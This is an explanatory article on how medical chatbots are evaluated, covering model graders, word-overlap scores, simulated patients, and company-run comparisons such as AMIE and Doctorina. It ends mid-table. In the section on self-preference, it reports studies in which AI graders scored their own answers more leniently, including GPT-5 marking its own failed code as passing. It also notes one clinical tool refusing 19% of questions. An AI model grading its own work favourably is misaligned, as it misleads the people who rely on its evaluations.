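Because a model did the grading, the researchers could run an experiment that would have taken doctors months to grade. They showed GPT-5 only the opening words of a case, asked for its answer, and repeated this with longer and longer extracts. For the diagnostic part, they used 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all published after GPT-5's training data ended. The full case descriptions usually run to more than 1,000 words.

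Given about 40 words or fewer per case, GPT-5 earned full credit on 21 of 50 cases (42%) when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten. That fell to 7 cases (14%) when only three guesses counted, and to 6 (12%) when only the first did. Many published studies use the ten-guess rule, so much of the accuracy they report may not depend on most of the information about the patient.

One extract ended after "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this". GPT-5's first guess, a rare brain inflammation associated with ovarian tumours, was correct. Nothing in those words points to the brain. But the journal selects unusual and instructive cases, and a model trained on many of them may have learned which diagnoses it is likely to publish for a woman of 19. An emergency doctor who made the same guess about every 19-year-old woman would nearly always be wrong.

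The grader may have given some of this credit by mistake. In one example from Buckley and colleagues, a 70-year-old woman had a hole between her gullet and the sac around her heart, a complication of treatment for an irregular heartbeat. GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid and two kinds of irregular heartbeat, and PrecepTron gave that answer full marks. The researchers call this a borderline judgement that may reflect the leniency of the physician whose scores PrecepTron was trained on. The 42% is also imprecise because it comes from only 50 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 57%.

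The other tasks point to a problem with the rubrics themselves. On all four Landmark cases, GPT-5 reached at least 80% of the available points within about 40 words, even when it had the wrong diagnosis. For a 65-year-old man who complained of a "lack of stamina", it listed depression, a hidden cancer such as bowel cancer, and heart failure, but he had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The rubric gives most of its points for proposing plausible diagnoses and arguing for and against them, which GPT-5 can do for almost any patient. A grader that applied this rubric perfectly would still give such an answer a high score, so Buckley and colleagues recommend tests that reveal a case in stages and reward a model for changing its diagnosis when new facts arrive.

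### Do models favour their own answers?

Evidence is mixed on whether a model grader gives higher marks to its own answers or to those of similarly built models from the same developer.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do the grading, using MedQADE, a benchmark the team introduced in July. Its 3,800 questions come from flashcards that German medical students use, and each question is a statement with one term missing. Five models supplied the missing terms, and ten physicians helped mark the answers. Nine models, including those five, then marked the same answers.

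The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority view almost as well as a typical physician agreed with the other nine, with a kappa of 0.69 compared with 0.71. But four of the five models marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other families did. Models also tended to grade other models from their own family more leniently. In five of six such comparisons, they marked answers correct 4 to 12 points more often than outside graders did. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct less often than outside graders did.

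Part of this may be leniency. Suppose a grader accepts 70% of every model's answers and the other graders accept 60%. It would seem to favour its own answers by ten points under this method, although it treats all the models alike. A model that has a fact wrong may also give a wrong answer and then accept it when grading. This would happen often on one-word answers, though the graders could also see the flashcard's answer.

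In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models both write and grade answers on HealthBench, with the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. They subtracted each grader's average generosity to all models so that general leniency would not count as self-preference. After this correction, GPT-5 scored itself four to five points too high out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points too high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored itself 1.5 points too high, and the two Llama models showed no consistent preference for themselves or each other. GPT-OSS-120B, which is also an OpenAI model, scored GPT-5 about two points too low, so graders do not always favour models from the same developer.

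Buckley and colleagues, by contrast, had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 answer the cases from four of their tasks and grade one another, and found no systematic self-preference. MedQADE may have given a different result because most of its graders were small or cheap models, but model size cannot explain why GPT-5 favoured its own answers on HealthBench and not here. Differences between the rubrics are a likelier explanation. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, and stronger on negative criteria than on positive ones. HealthBench has many criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and many negative ones, whereas the GRAND-ROUNDS rubrics mostly cover diagnosis, reasoning and treatment.

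Vague criteria explain only part of the bias. Pombal and colleagues also had the models judge computer programs, where running the code proves whether it works. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. Taking a majority vote among several graders reduced the bias in their experiments but did not remove it.

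MedQADE also let graders decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise. Doctors and models used this option differently, which agreement figures don't show. The typical physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders closest to the physicians, never declined in 19,000 answers. A panel of doctors therefore gives some warning of where its grades are weakest, which most model graders don't do.

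### When one company writes the test, grades it and enters it

OpenAI commissioned the HealthBench questions and criteria, chose its own GPT-4.1 as the grader, and entered its own models. It also uses both versions of the benchmark to measure its progress on ChatGPT. Each of these practices could give its models an unintended advantage.

The criteria reflect what OpenAI and the physicians it recruited consider a good answer. According to OpenAI, its network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 model responses, and it uses their feedback both to shape how ChatGPT answers health questions and to write criteria for its tests. A model shaped by these doctors' preferences should do well on a test built from the same preferences, even if it has never seen the test questions. Another company's model might give equally safe advice in a style these doctors like less.

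The grader may then lack the same knowledge as the chatbot. Suppose a new guideline has halved the maximum dose of a drug, but neither model's training data includes it, so the chatbot gives the old dose. The grader will probably pass this answer if the criterion is "gives accurate dosing information". It will mark the answer wrong if the criterion is "states that the maximum is 20 mg a day", because the physician who wrote the rubric supplied the fact. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that agreement figures cannot distinguish accurate grading from this kind of shared gap in knowledge. Of the 49 studies in their review, 36 used a GPT model as a grader, and only two tested whether graders favoured their own output.

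GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.1 points on HealthBench Professional, and GPT-5's preference for itself on the original test was about four times as large. A bias of that size would be enough to reverse the order of the two models, but not to explain the 12-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians over Claude. None of these studies measured GPT-4.1's bias towards later OpenAI models, so the true effect could be larger, smaller or zero. The choice of cases may even have worked against OpenAI, if the doctors were looking for weaknesses in its own models.

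### What model graders do well

Tests graded without a model are usually much smaller. If a physician needed one minute per criterion, marking a single model's answers to all of HealthBench would take about 810 hours, or 20 working weeks, and the work would have to be repeated for each new model. The studies in the previous section graded a few dozen or a few hundred answers, often too few to show a difference between the chatbots.

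A model grader also applies the same standard to every chatbot, as long as nobody changes its version or instructions. When researchers use a new panel of doctors each year, a chatbot's score can rise because the new panel is more lenient. A fixed grader that makes consistent errors can still show whether a company's models are improving, if those errors do not favour the newer models.

OpenAI partly addressed the worry about circularity by releasing the conversations, the criteria and the physicians' verdicts. This let Inspect Evals rerun the test with another grader and let Borgohain and Mariathas measure how often the physicians disagreed. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading each response against criteria written by physicians is "a very good way" to run such evaluations.

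OpenAI has also compared its models with doctors without using a model grader. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses from doctors and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. This supports the HealthBench results, because physicians cannot share a language model's blind spots in the way a model grader can. But OpenAI ran this comparison too, so the evidence is not independent. OpenAI also does not report in its account whether the panel was blinded.

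Other teams can reduce the remaining doubt with moderate effort. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark, uses two graders from different families, GPT-5.1 and a small Qwen model trained under physicians' supervision. Buckley and colleagues advise anyone using a model grader on a new task to first have at least two physicians score 50 to 100 responses, including some poor ones. They also recommend publishing how well the grader agrees with the physicians alongside how well the physicians agree with each other. For a rubric like HealthBench's, at one minute per criterion, two physicians could check 100 answers in about 37 hours.

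## How are conversations between doctor and patient tested?

HealthBench gives a chatbot a conversation that has already taken place and scores only its next reply. A doctor in a consultation starts with much less, often a single complaint, and has to find out the rest by asking. Two chatbots that start with the same patient can therefore end up with different facts, because they may ask different questions.

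The woman with high potassium in the earlier exam question might say only that her legs feel heavy. One chatbot asks about new medicines, learns that her doctor added a drug three weeks ago, and sends her for a blood test. Another asks about exercise and back pain, and decides she has strained a muscle. Both might have picked spironolactone from a list of four drugs. A grader who sees only the two conclusions can't tell whether the second chatbot lacked the knowledge or failed to ask about new medicines. Testers also need somebody to play the patient, because no script can answer every question a chatbot might ask.

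### Similarity to a doctor's reply

The cheapest method avoids these difficulties by testing a single reply instead of a conversation. Testers take a patient's message from a medical website, have the chatbot answer it, and use a program to calculate how closely the answer resembles the one a doctor wrote.

The oldest programs count the words that the chatbot's reply shares with the doctor's. *When Metrics Disagree* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ones. BLEU, which came from machine translation, measures how much of the chatbot's wording also occurs in the doctor's reply, and penalises very short answers. ROUGE-1 combines precision, the share of the chatbot's words that occur in the doctor's reply, with recall, the share of the doctor's words that occur in the chatbot's reply. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs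 of neighbouring words, and METEOR also accepts synonyms.

Suppose a doctor wrote, "You should not take ibuprofen while you are on this medicine." The table shows how two invented chatbot replies score against that sentence.

| Chatbot's reply | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You should take ibuprofen while you are on this medicine. | 10 of 10 | 10 of 11 | 0.95 |
| Avoid ibuprofen until you finish these tablets. | 2 of 7 | 2 of 11 | 0.22 |

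The first reply differs from the doctor's only by the word "not", and could put the patient in hospital. The second gives the doctor's advice in different words but scores less than a quarter as high as the first.

BERTScore handles the second reply better. It uses BERT, an older language model, to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. *Way to Specialist* (2024) explains that the program matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, averages the similarities in both directions, and combines the two averages with the same formula as ROUGE-1. The similarity between "tablets" and "medicine" can now count towards the score.

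BERTScore still gives the first reply a high score, though, because all ten of its words appear in the doctor's eleven-word sentence and only "not" is missing. If the ten shared words each score 0.97 and "not" scores 0.60 with its nearest match, recall is 0.94, precision is 0.97, and the dangerous reply gets a BERTScore of 0.95.

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trace the problem to BERT, which gives too little weight to "not". They retrained BLEURT, a similar score, on pairs of sentences that included negated versions. On a set of translations with deliberate errors, the new score was about six times as sensitive to negation as a standard version of BLEURT. It was still barely sensitive to changed numbers, which in a medical answer could be doses.

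Tests on medical text have found the same weaknesses. *MORQA* (2025) compared automatic scores with experts' ratings of medical answers, and most of the correlations for ROUGE were below 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. *ReEvalMed* (2025) reports that a BERT-based score was robust to harmless rewording in radiology reports but poor at detecting clinically harmful changes.

Similarity scores are more useful for ranking whole systems than for judging single answers, because errors on single answers can average out. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) collected human judgements of 2,800 answers from 28 AI systems to patients' questions about hospital stays. Similarity to answers written by clinicians strongly indicated which systems answered best, but was less reliable for individual answers. The clinicians wrote those reference answers for the test, whereas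 many published comparisons use replies that doctors had already posted on a website.

### ChatDoctor's lead over ChatGPT

Li, Li and colleagues (2023) published an early and influential comparison of chatbots' replies with doctors' replies in *ChatDoctor*. They taught LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, to follow instructions using 52,000 general examples, then trained it on about 100,000 patient-doctor exchanges from the website HealthCareMagic. They compared the replies of the resulting model, also called ChatDoctor, and ChatGPT with those of doctors in roughly 10,000 exchanges from another site, iCliniq.

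| BERTScore | ChatGPT | ChatDoctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.8370 | 0.8444 | 0.0074 |
| Recall | 0.8445 | 0.8451 | 0.0006 |
| Combined | 0.8406 | 0.8446 | 0.0040 |

ChatDoctor's combined lead was 0.004, while each model's scores varied from answer to answer by about 0.014. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random ChatDoctor answer would beat a random ChatGPT answer only about 58% of the time. Yet the p-value was around 10⁻¹¹¹, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the lead. The result illustrates McKinney and colleagues' caution that a very small difference can be statistically significant in a large sample.

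Nearly all of the lead came from precision. The two models covered the doctors' wording about equally well, but ChatGPT added more text that the doctors had not written. That extra text may have included padding, useful advice, or both.

One of the published examples shows how this can go wrong. A patient felt a sharp pain near the spine while lifting weights, and it hurt to breathe. The iCliniq doctor thought it was a muscle strain but advised getting immediate help if the pain seriously disturbed breathing. ChatGPT recommended urgent care because of a possible rib or back injury. ChatDoctor diagnosed a strain that would pass in a few days. Li and colleagues present ChatDoctor's answer as the better match to the doctor's, and it was, but it left out the warning about breathing, which was the most important part of the doctor's answer.

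The test set was independent in that it came from a different website, but Li and colleagues do not report checking it for overlap with the training data. Even without overlap, part of the gap between ChatDoctor and ChatGPT could reflect style. ChatDoctor had learned from 100,000 replies how doctors write on consultation sites, including openings such as "thank you for posting your query", while ChatGPT had no such training for the test.

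*GEP* (2025) describes a recalculation of ChatDoctor's BERTScore with two versions of the language model that BERTScore relies on. One version gave 0.84 and the other gave 0.53. The version that gave 0.84 also gave very high scores to pairs of unrelated sentences, so a score of 0.84 does not mean that 84% of the advice was right.

ChatDoctor and the ChatGPT of 2023 are obsolete, but researchers still use this kind of scoring. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), GPT-4.1 has a BERTScore of 0.853, and a Llama model small enough to run on a phone has 0.851. *DocTalk* (2026) reports a BERTScore of 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.23 on a separate measure of whether its answers contained the right medical concepts.

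Other developers used language models as graders. HuatuoGPT, a Chinese dialogue model, was evaluated by both GPT-4 and humans. A model grader can detect a missing "not", though it may have the biases described in the previous section. The choice of method can also change which model ranks higher. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 medical exchanges written by ChatGPT. The trained model improved on every word-overlap score, but GPT-4's judgements slightly favoured the original. No doctors graded the answers, so this small study can't show which judgement was better.

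Even with a better grader, the patient's replies in a fixed transcript can't change to fit the chatbot's questions. If the doctor on the website asked about medicines and the chatbot asks about travel, the patient's next recorded message will still be about medicines. Testing the chatbot's own questions requires someone to answer them.

### Turning exam questions into conversations

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, used a language model to play the patient. Their test, CRAFT-MD, has 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA. The patient model receives the vignette and answers questions in everyday language. The model under test sees only the opening complaint, asks about symptoms, history and medicines, and names a diagnosis when it is ready. A third model checks the diagnosis.

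The researchers tested four models in several formats. In one, the model received the patient's opening complaint but could not ask questions. In another, a program condensed the finished conversation into a paragraph before the model gave its diagnosis. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| What GPT-4 had to work with | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| The full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
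| A summary of its conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The conversation itself | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The opening complaint only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

With four answer options, GPT-4's accuracy fell 19.3 percentage points when a conversation replaced the vignette. GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model dropped about as much, while LLaMA-2-7b, which started with lower accuracy, dropped 7.6 points. Switching to a conversation and also removing the answer options lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 82.0% to 26.4%.

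The summaries raised GPT-4's score by 4.2 points, although they contained only what the simulated patient had revealed. That part of the fall in its score therefore seems to come from having to piece together facts scattered over many messages. The other 15.1 points probably come mostly from facts the patient never revealed. Dermatologists who reviewed a sample of conversations about skin disease judged that GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations.

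GPT-4 could not have learned some of the missing facts from a patient. Exam vignettes include many blood results and examination findings, and a patient at home can't report a potassium level of 6.2. CRAFT-MD instructed the models to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, but gave them no separate way to order a test. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* describes a later version with an extra program that supplies such findings on request, which is closer to what a hospital doctor could do.

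The simulated patient was reliable on the facts in its vignette. The dermatologists found its answers relevant and complete 94% of the time, and they agreed with the model grader's verdicts on 93% of diagnoses. But when asked about a symptom the vignette didn't mention, the simulated patient sometimes denied having it instead of saying it had no information. Johri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the models look worse than they were.

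CRAFT-MD also lacks a human comparison for the conversations. Dermatologists who read the skin cases as vignettes diagnosed 86% correctly with answer options and 87% without them. They might also lose accuracy if they had to question the same simulated patient, so it is hard to judge how bad a 19-point loss is. The models tested are now very old. Johri and colleagues date their GPT-4 version to November 2024, but the journal had accepted the article that October, so the correct year is probably 2023. The study shows that vignette scores can greatly overstate performance in conversation, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for current models.

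The main advantage of simulated patients is speed. Johri and colleagues estimate that 10,000 conversations take two or three days of computing and about 16 hours of experts' time, compared with some 1,150 hours of human work if people played the patients and graded the results. Researchers can also vary the patient's behaviour. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, GPT-4o mini plays patients who have already settled on a wrong diagnosis and stress whatever supports it. Doctors do see patients like this, but real users may still behave quite differently from simulated ones.

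### AMIE and the patient actors

Google tested its medical chatbot, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), with human actors. AMIE was a version of Google's PaLM 2 model trained for medical conversation. Its training included transcripts of real consultations and thousands of simulated ones, in which AMIE played the doctor, the patient and a critic that had access to the right diagnosis.

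Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors, ten in Canada and ten in India. The doctors had a median of seven years' experience after training. The researchers modelled the study on the practical exams in which medical students move between rooms and question actors. Two exam centres prepared 159 scenarios, each with a correct diagnosis and a list of acceptable alternatives.

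For each scenario, the study had the following steps:

- A patient actor held two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order. The actors did not know which was which, and neither AMIE nor the doctors were allowed to reveal it.
- The actor rated each consultation on 26 qualities, such as politeness, listening and honesty, mostly on five-point scales adapted from British questionnaires and exams for doctors.
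- AMIE and the doctor each listed between three and ten possible diagnoses in order, with a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up.
- Three specialists in the relevant field, out of a pool of 33, rated both consultations and both plans on 32 qualities without knowing who had produced them. The majority decided whether a diagnosis was correct, and the median counted for the other ratings.

AMIE did significantly better than the doctors on 30 of the specialists' 32 ratings and 25 of the actors' 26. The specialists found no significant difference in how often AMIE and the doctors made things up or in whether they referred patients for in-person care appropriately. The one actors' rating on which AMIE did not do significantly better was acknowledging mistakes, which applied to few conversations. The preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), reports slightly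 lower counts, 28 of 32 and 24 of 26, from 149 scenarios.

AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate, whether the specialists counted only the first one or the whole list. The doctors listed 5.4 diagnoses on average and AMIE usually gave more. A longer list helps when whole lists are compared, but it can't explain AMIE's lead on the first diagnosis.

AMIE apparently got this lead by making better use of what patients said, not by asking better questions. When the researchers had it diagnose from transcripts of the doctors' consultations, it did about as well as it had from its own transcripts, and better than the doctors themselves. A program graded these diagnoses, but its grades closely matched the specialists' elsewhere in the study.

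### Doctors on an unfamiliar keyboard

Doctors rarely hold live consultations by text, which Tu and colleagues call the most important limitation of their study. Doctors normally see and hear the patient, and notice a limp, a grey face or a pause before an answer. Tu and colleagues write that doctors are more used to telephone and video, and mainly use text for matters such as repeat prescriptions and test results. The doctors had two practice sessions but no formal training in the format, while AMIE had been trained for it. Tu and colleagues accept that the doctors might have performed differently with more practice, and that the results do not represent usual care, in person or online. They chose text because most people use language models that way, and because it put AMIE and the doctors under the same restriction.

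The objection most weakens the ratings for empathy and communication, which made up the majority of the 58 qualities. AMIE's messages were better organised and, like ChatGPT's in the Reddit comparison, longer. Tu and colleagues suggest that this could have made the messages seem to have taken more time. It may also have let the actors and specialists tell which conversation was AMIE's.

The objection is weaker for the diagnoses, because AMIE did better than the doctors even when it worked from transcripts of their own conversations with patients. Typing may still have distracted the doctors, but they had the same written information.

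The choice of patients is a more serious problem for the diagnostic result. Only ten of the 159 scenarios were designed mainly around patients with no new disease to worry about, yet Tu and colleagues point out that most work in primary care is ruling disease out. A system that found something wrong with everybody would lose little accuracy in this test, but in a clinic it would cause much needless worry and testing. In separate simulations, AMIE's diagnoses were also less accurate when the patient had poor English.

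Google has since extended the method, so the 2025 results describe an old version of AMIE. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), actors could upload skin photographs and heart tracings. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compares 21 doctors with a version of AMIE that uses Gemini, over 100 scenarios with several visits each. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) compares AMIE with human clinicians under the same restrictions and adds oversight by a physician. Sharing the restrictions makes the comparison fair to AMIE, but clinicians may also be unused to following rules designed for an AI system.

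### A company tests its own product

Doctorina is a chatbot for patients, built by a company in Cyprus. It divides the tasks of questioning the patient and writing the advice among several OpenAI models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared it with eight doctors in Poland and four general-purpose models. Six of the paper's nine authors work for Doctorina or have ties to it.

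Clinicians from outside the company wrote 150 cases in Polish, and the mix of diseases followed Polish health service records. OpenAI's o3 played the patient, describing the complaint in a sentence or two and revealing other facts only when asked. Physician reviewers compared each final answer with the reference answer and rated the proposed tests and treatment, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores out of 100.

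| | First diagnosis correct | Diagnosis correct or an accepted alternative | Tests | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 82.0% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 78.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 85.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

The design controls for several problems that often distort such comparisons. Everyone started with the same cases and opening complaints, and had to ask for the remaining facts, which were the same for all. Three clinicians had to approve every reference answer. An independent observer watched the doctors' session, and a technical failure by Doctorina counted as a wrong answer. Doctorina's 25-point lead over the doctors on the first diagnosis has a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 33 points,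 so luck in the choice of cases is unlikely to explain it.

The doctors worked under difficult conditions, however. Each completed 30 text consultations in one session of about six hours, or 12 minutes per case without breaks, and could not look anything up. Three of the eight were still in training. The result therefore applies to tired doctors without reference works, who are a weaker comparison group than family doctors working under normal conditions.

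The reviewers could also see whether an answer came from Doctorina or a doctor. This matters more for judgements such as whether a treatment plan is "good" or "adequate" than for the diagnosis, which either matches the reference or doesn't. The company kept only one rating per answer, so nobody can calculate how well the reviewers agreed.

Doctorina went through the cases four times. The researchers excluded two runs because, according to the head of development, they came from a different version of the software. Of the other two, they used the one with fewer technical failures for the main results, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured Doctorina. After the study, they also made the first diagnosis the only main outcome, because the reviewers' forms did not record what the original plan required. These choices are less worrying because Doctorina's lead over the doctors was large,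 and the other included run gave nearly the same lead, 23.7 points.

The second run also helps check reliability. Doctorina got 82.0% of first diagnoses right in the first run and 80.7% in the second, but the result changed in 22 of the 150 cases, with 12 right only in the first run and 10 only in the second. Some of these changes were technical failures, which also leave a patient without a correct diagnosis.

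The ranking of the AI systems is much less certain. Doctorina's 3.3-point lead over Kimi K3 has a confidence interval from −4.0 to 10.0, so Kimi could easily be better. Claude Opus 5 had the highest scores for tests and treatment, and its lead over Doctorina on treatment grew from 2.9 to 8.3 points when the researchers used Doctorina's other run. The general-purpose models were run more than two months after Doctorina, and a separate group of reviewers graded them. One of the four reviewers graded 104 of the 150 cases, so much of each model's score depends on one person's standards.

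Doctorina also had instructions that its developers had designed for medical consultations, while the general-purpose models got a single sentence telling them to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient. That sentence resembles what a member of the public might type, but results from it don't show what the models could do with better instructions. Doctorina used o3 to question a patient also played by o3. Two copies of one model may communicate unusually well, and the study did not test whether another simulated patient would have changed the ranking.

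As in Google's scenarios, the patients in the Polish cases nearly always had a condition to diagnose. The researchers left out visits recorded only as a symptom or for administrative reasons, so the test can't show how often Doctorina would wrongly diagnose a disease in a patient who was just tired.

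## Why did two 2026 studies rank the same products in opposite orders?

Doctorina is one of many medical systems whose developers say they beat general-purpose models. These developers usually claim that extra training on medical text has made an ordinary model better at medicine. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing seven medical language models with the general-purpose models they were built from. One of the seven was BioMistral, the open model Mistral with further training on biomedical articles.

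The researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately. Suppose a medical model scores 64% with the prompt its developers prefer, and the original model scores 60% with that prompt but 66% with one that suits it better. Medical training then seems to have raised the score by four points or lowered it by two, depending on the original model's prompt.

Most of the claimed gains disappeared when each model had its own prompt and the comparison accounted for chance. When each prompt included three worked examples, the medical models beat the models they were adapted from in 12.1% of comparisons, tied with them in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%.

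Those models are old, and extra training is only one way to make a medical product. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI also search medical sources before they answer, which might help even if medical training does not. In June 2026, two research teams published tests comparing OpenEvidence with recent general-purpose models. One team found it worse than all of them, and the other found it better than all of them.

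### The two studies side by side

The first study came from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. An early version appeared in 2025 as *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues), and *Nature Medicine* published a much-changed final version on 12 June 2026. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the second study, is a preprint released about two weeks later.

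The table covers the part of each study in which doctors graded answers to real clinicians' questions.

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical AI tools | OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, February 2026 | OpenEvidence, June 2026 |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Questions | 100 from the hospital's internal GPT service | 620 from OpenEvidence |
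| Access to the clinical AI tools | By hand, through a web browser | Through an API, a direct connection for software |
| Graders | 12 US doctors | 149 US doctors |
| Specialty matched to question | No | Yes |
| Scoring | Each answer alone, 1 to 4, on four qualities | Pairwise comparison on five qualities |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.38 |
| Company role | OpenEvidence took no part, and says NYU wanted to build a rival product | OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the graders |
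| Best-rated system | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only general-purpose model in both studies, and only the NYU study tested UpToDate Expert AI. The reversal therefore concerns OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues provide no evidence for or against NYU's low ranking of UpToDate.

### How peer review changed the NYU study

In the December 2025 version, which involved no doctors, Vishwanath and colleagues used 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 conversations from HealthBench. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and GPT-5 ranked first.

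In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the HealthBench test, the grader and the winning model. The reviewer added that both question sets were public, so the general-purpose models might have trained on them, and that two clinical AI tools were too few to represent the category. Another reviewer asked whether a low communication mark meant an answer would be hard for doctors to follow or hard for patients, since the clinical AI tools' answers are meant for doctors.

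The editor asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians, and the team responded with the 100 hospital questions. The team also replaced GPT-4.1 as the HealthBench grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This made the grading less dependent on OpenAI, but all three graders were now also among the products being compared. The team dropped its statistical comparison of the two categories, along with adoption figures the companies had supplied.

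In the second round, the first reviewer argued that the doctors' grades should be the main evidence and HealthBench only a supplement, and the authors agreed. They rejected a suggestion to give all the answers the same length and format, because a clinician who uses a product also has to deal with its layout. They acknowledged not having compared the quality of the citations, one of the main reasons to use a clinical AI tool.

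The public benchmark comparison was still unfair in one way. The clinical AI tools had answered those questions between September and November 2025, while the general-purpose models answered them in February 2026, after the team had switched to newer versions. The hospital questions were the only ones that all the products answered in February.

### What the NYU doctors disliked

For the hospital questions, three of the 12 doctors graded each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The comparison also included Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results. Graders could leave notes, and the team sorted the notes on low-scoring answers by type of fault.

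| System | Average score (1 to 4) | Notes of factual errors | Notes of safety-critical omissions | Notes of disorganised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

OpenEvidence drew about as many notes of factual errors as GPT-5.2 and Claude, but far more of omissions and poor organisation. It averaged only 2.84 for clarity. If the overall score is a plain average of the four qualities, it averaged 3.37 on the other three, and raising its clarity to that level would have closed nearly half of its gap with Claude.

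The authors concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The graders' notes only partly support this, because omitting a safety warning is a medical fault as well as a communication fault. The counts are only a rough guide, since writing a note was optional and several graders may have noted the same fault.

UpToDate's low score may have a different cause. It refused to answer 19% of the questions, while the three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence refused 1% to 3%. If a refusal got the lowest mark, 1, for every quality, UpToDate's average on the questions it did answer would be 3.68 ((3.17 − 0.19) ÷ 0.81), about level with Gemini. If refusals did not count towards the average, its answers were the worst of the six. Getting no answer is a different problem from getting a bad one, because the doctor loses only a few seconds and can look elsewhere.

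The graders also flagged answers they considered harmful or that contained invented facts. The team found no significant difference between the six systems on either measure, but 100 questions are too few to rule out a real difference. If two equally safe systems produced eight harmful answers between them, all to different questions, chance alone would split them 6 to 2, or more unevenly, 29% of the time. One system could therefore give harmful answers three times as often as another without this test detecting it.

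### Wins, losses and ties

Feng and colleagues showed each doctor two answers to the same question and asked which was better, and by how much. The doctor could also call them about equal. The main result is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ all comparisons

The win difference runs from −100% for a system that always loses to 100% for one that always wins. On accuracy, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons, lost in 14.7% and tied in 40.3%, for a win difference of 30.3 points. Gemini beat Claude in 28.5% of their comparisons, lost in 26.4% and tied in 45.1%, for a win difference of 2.1 points.

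A product can therefore have a clear lead with a win rate below 50%. Readers who saw only that OpenEvidence "won 45%" might think it usually lost.

Each system's overall figure is the simple average of its win differences against the other three. The main analysis used the 100 doctors who saw the answers without citations.

| Win difference | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
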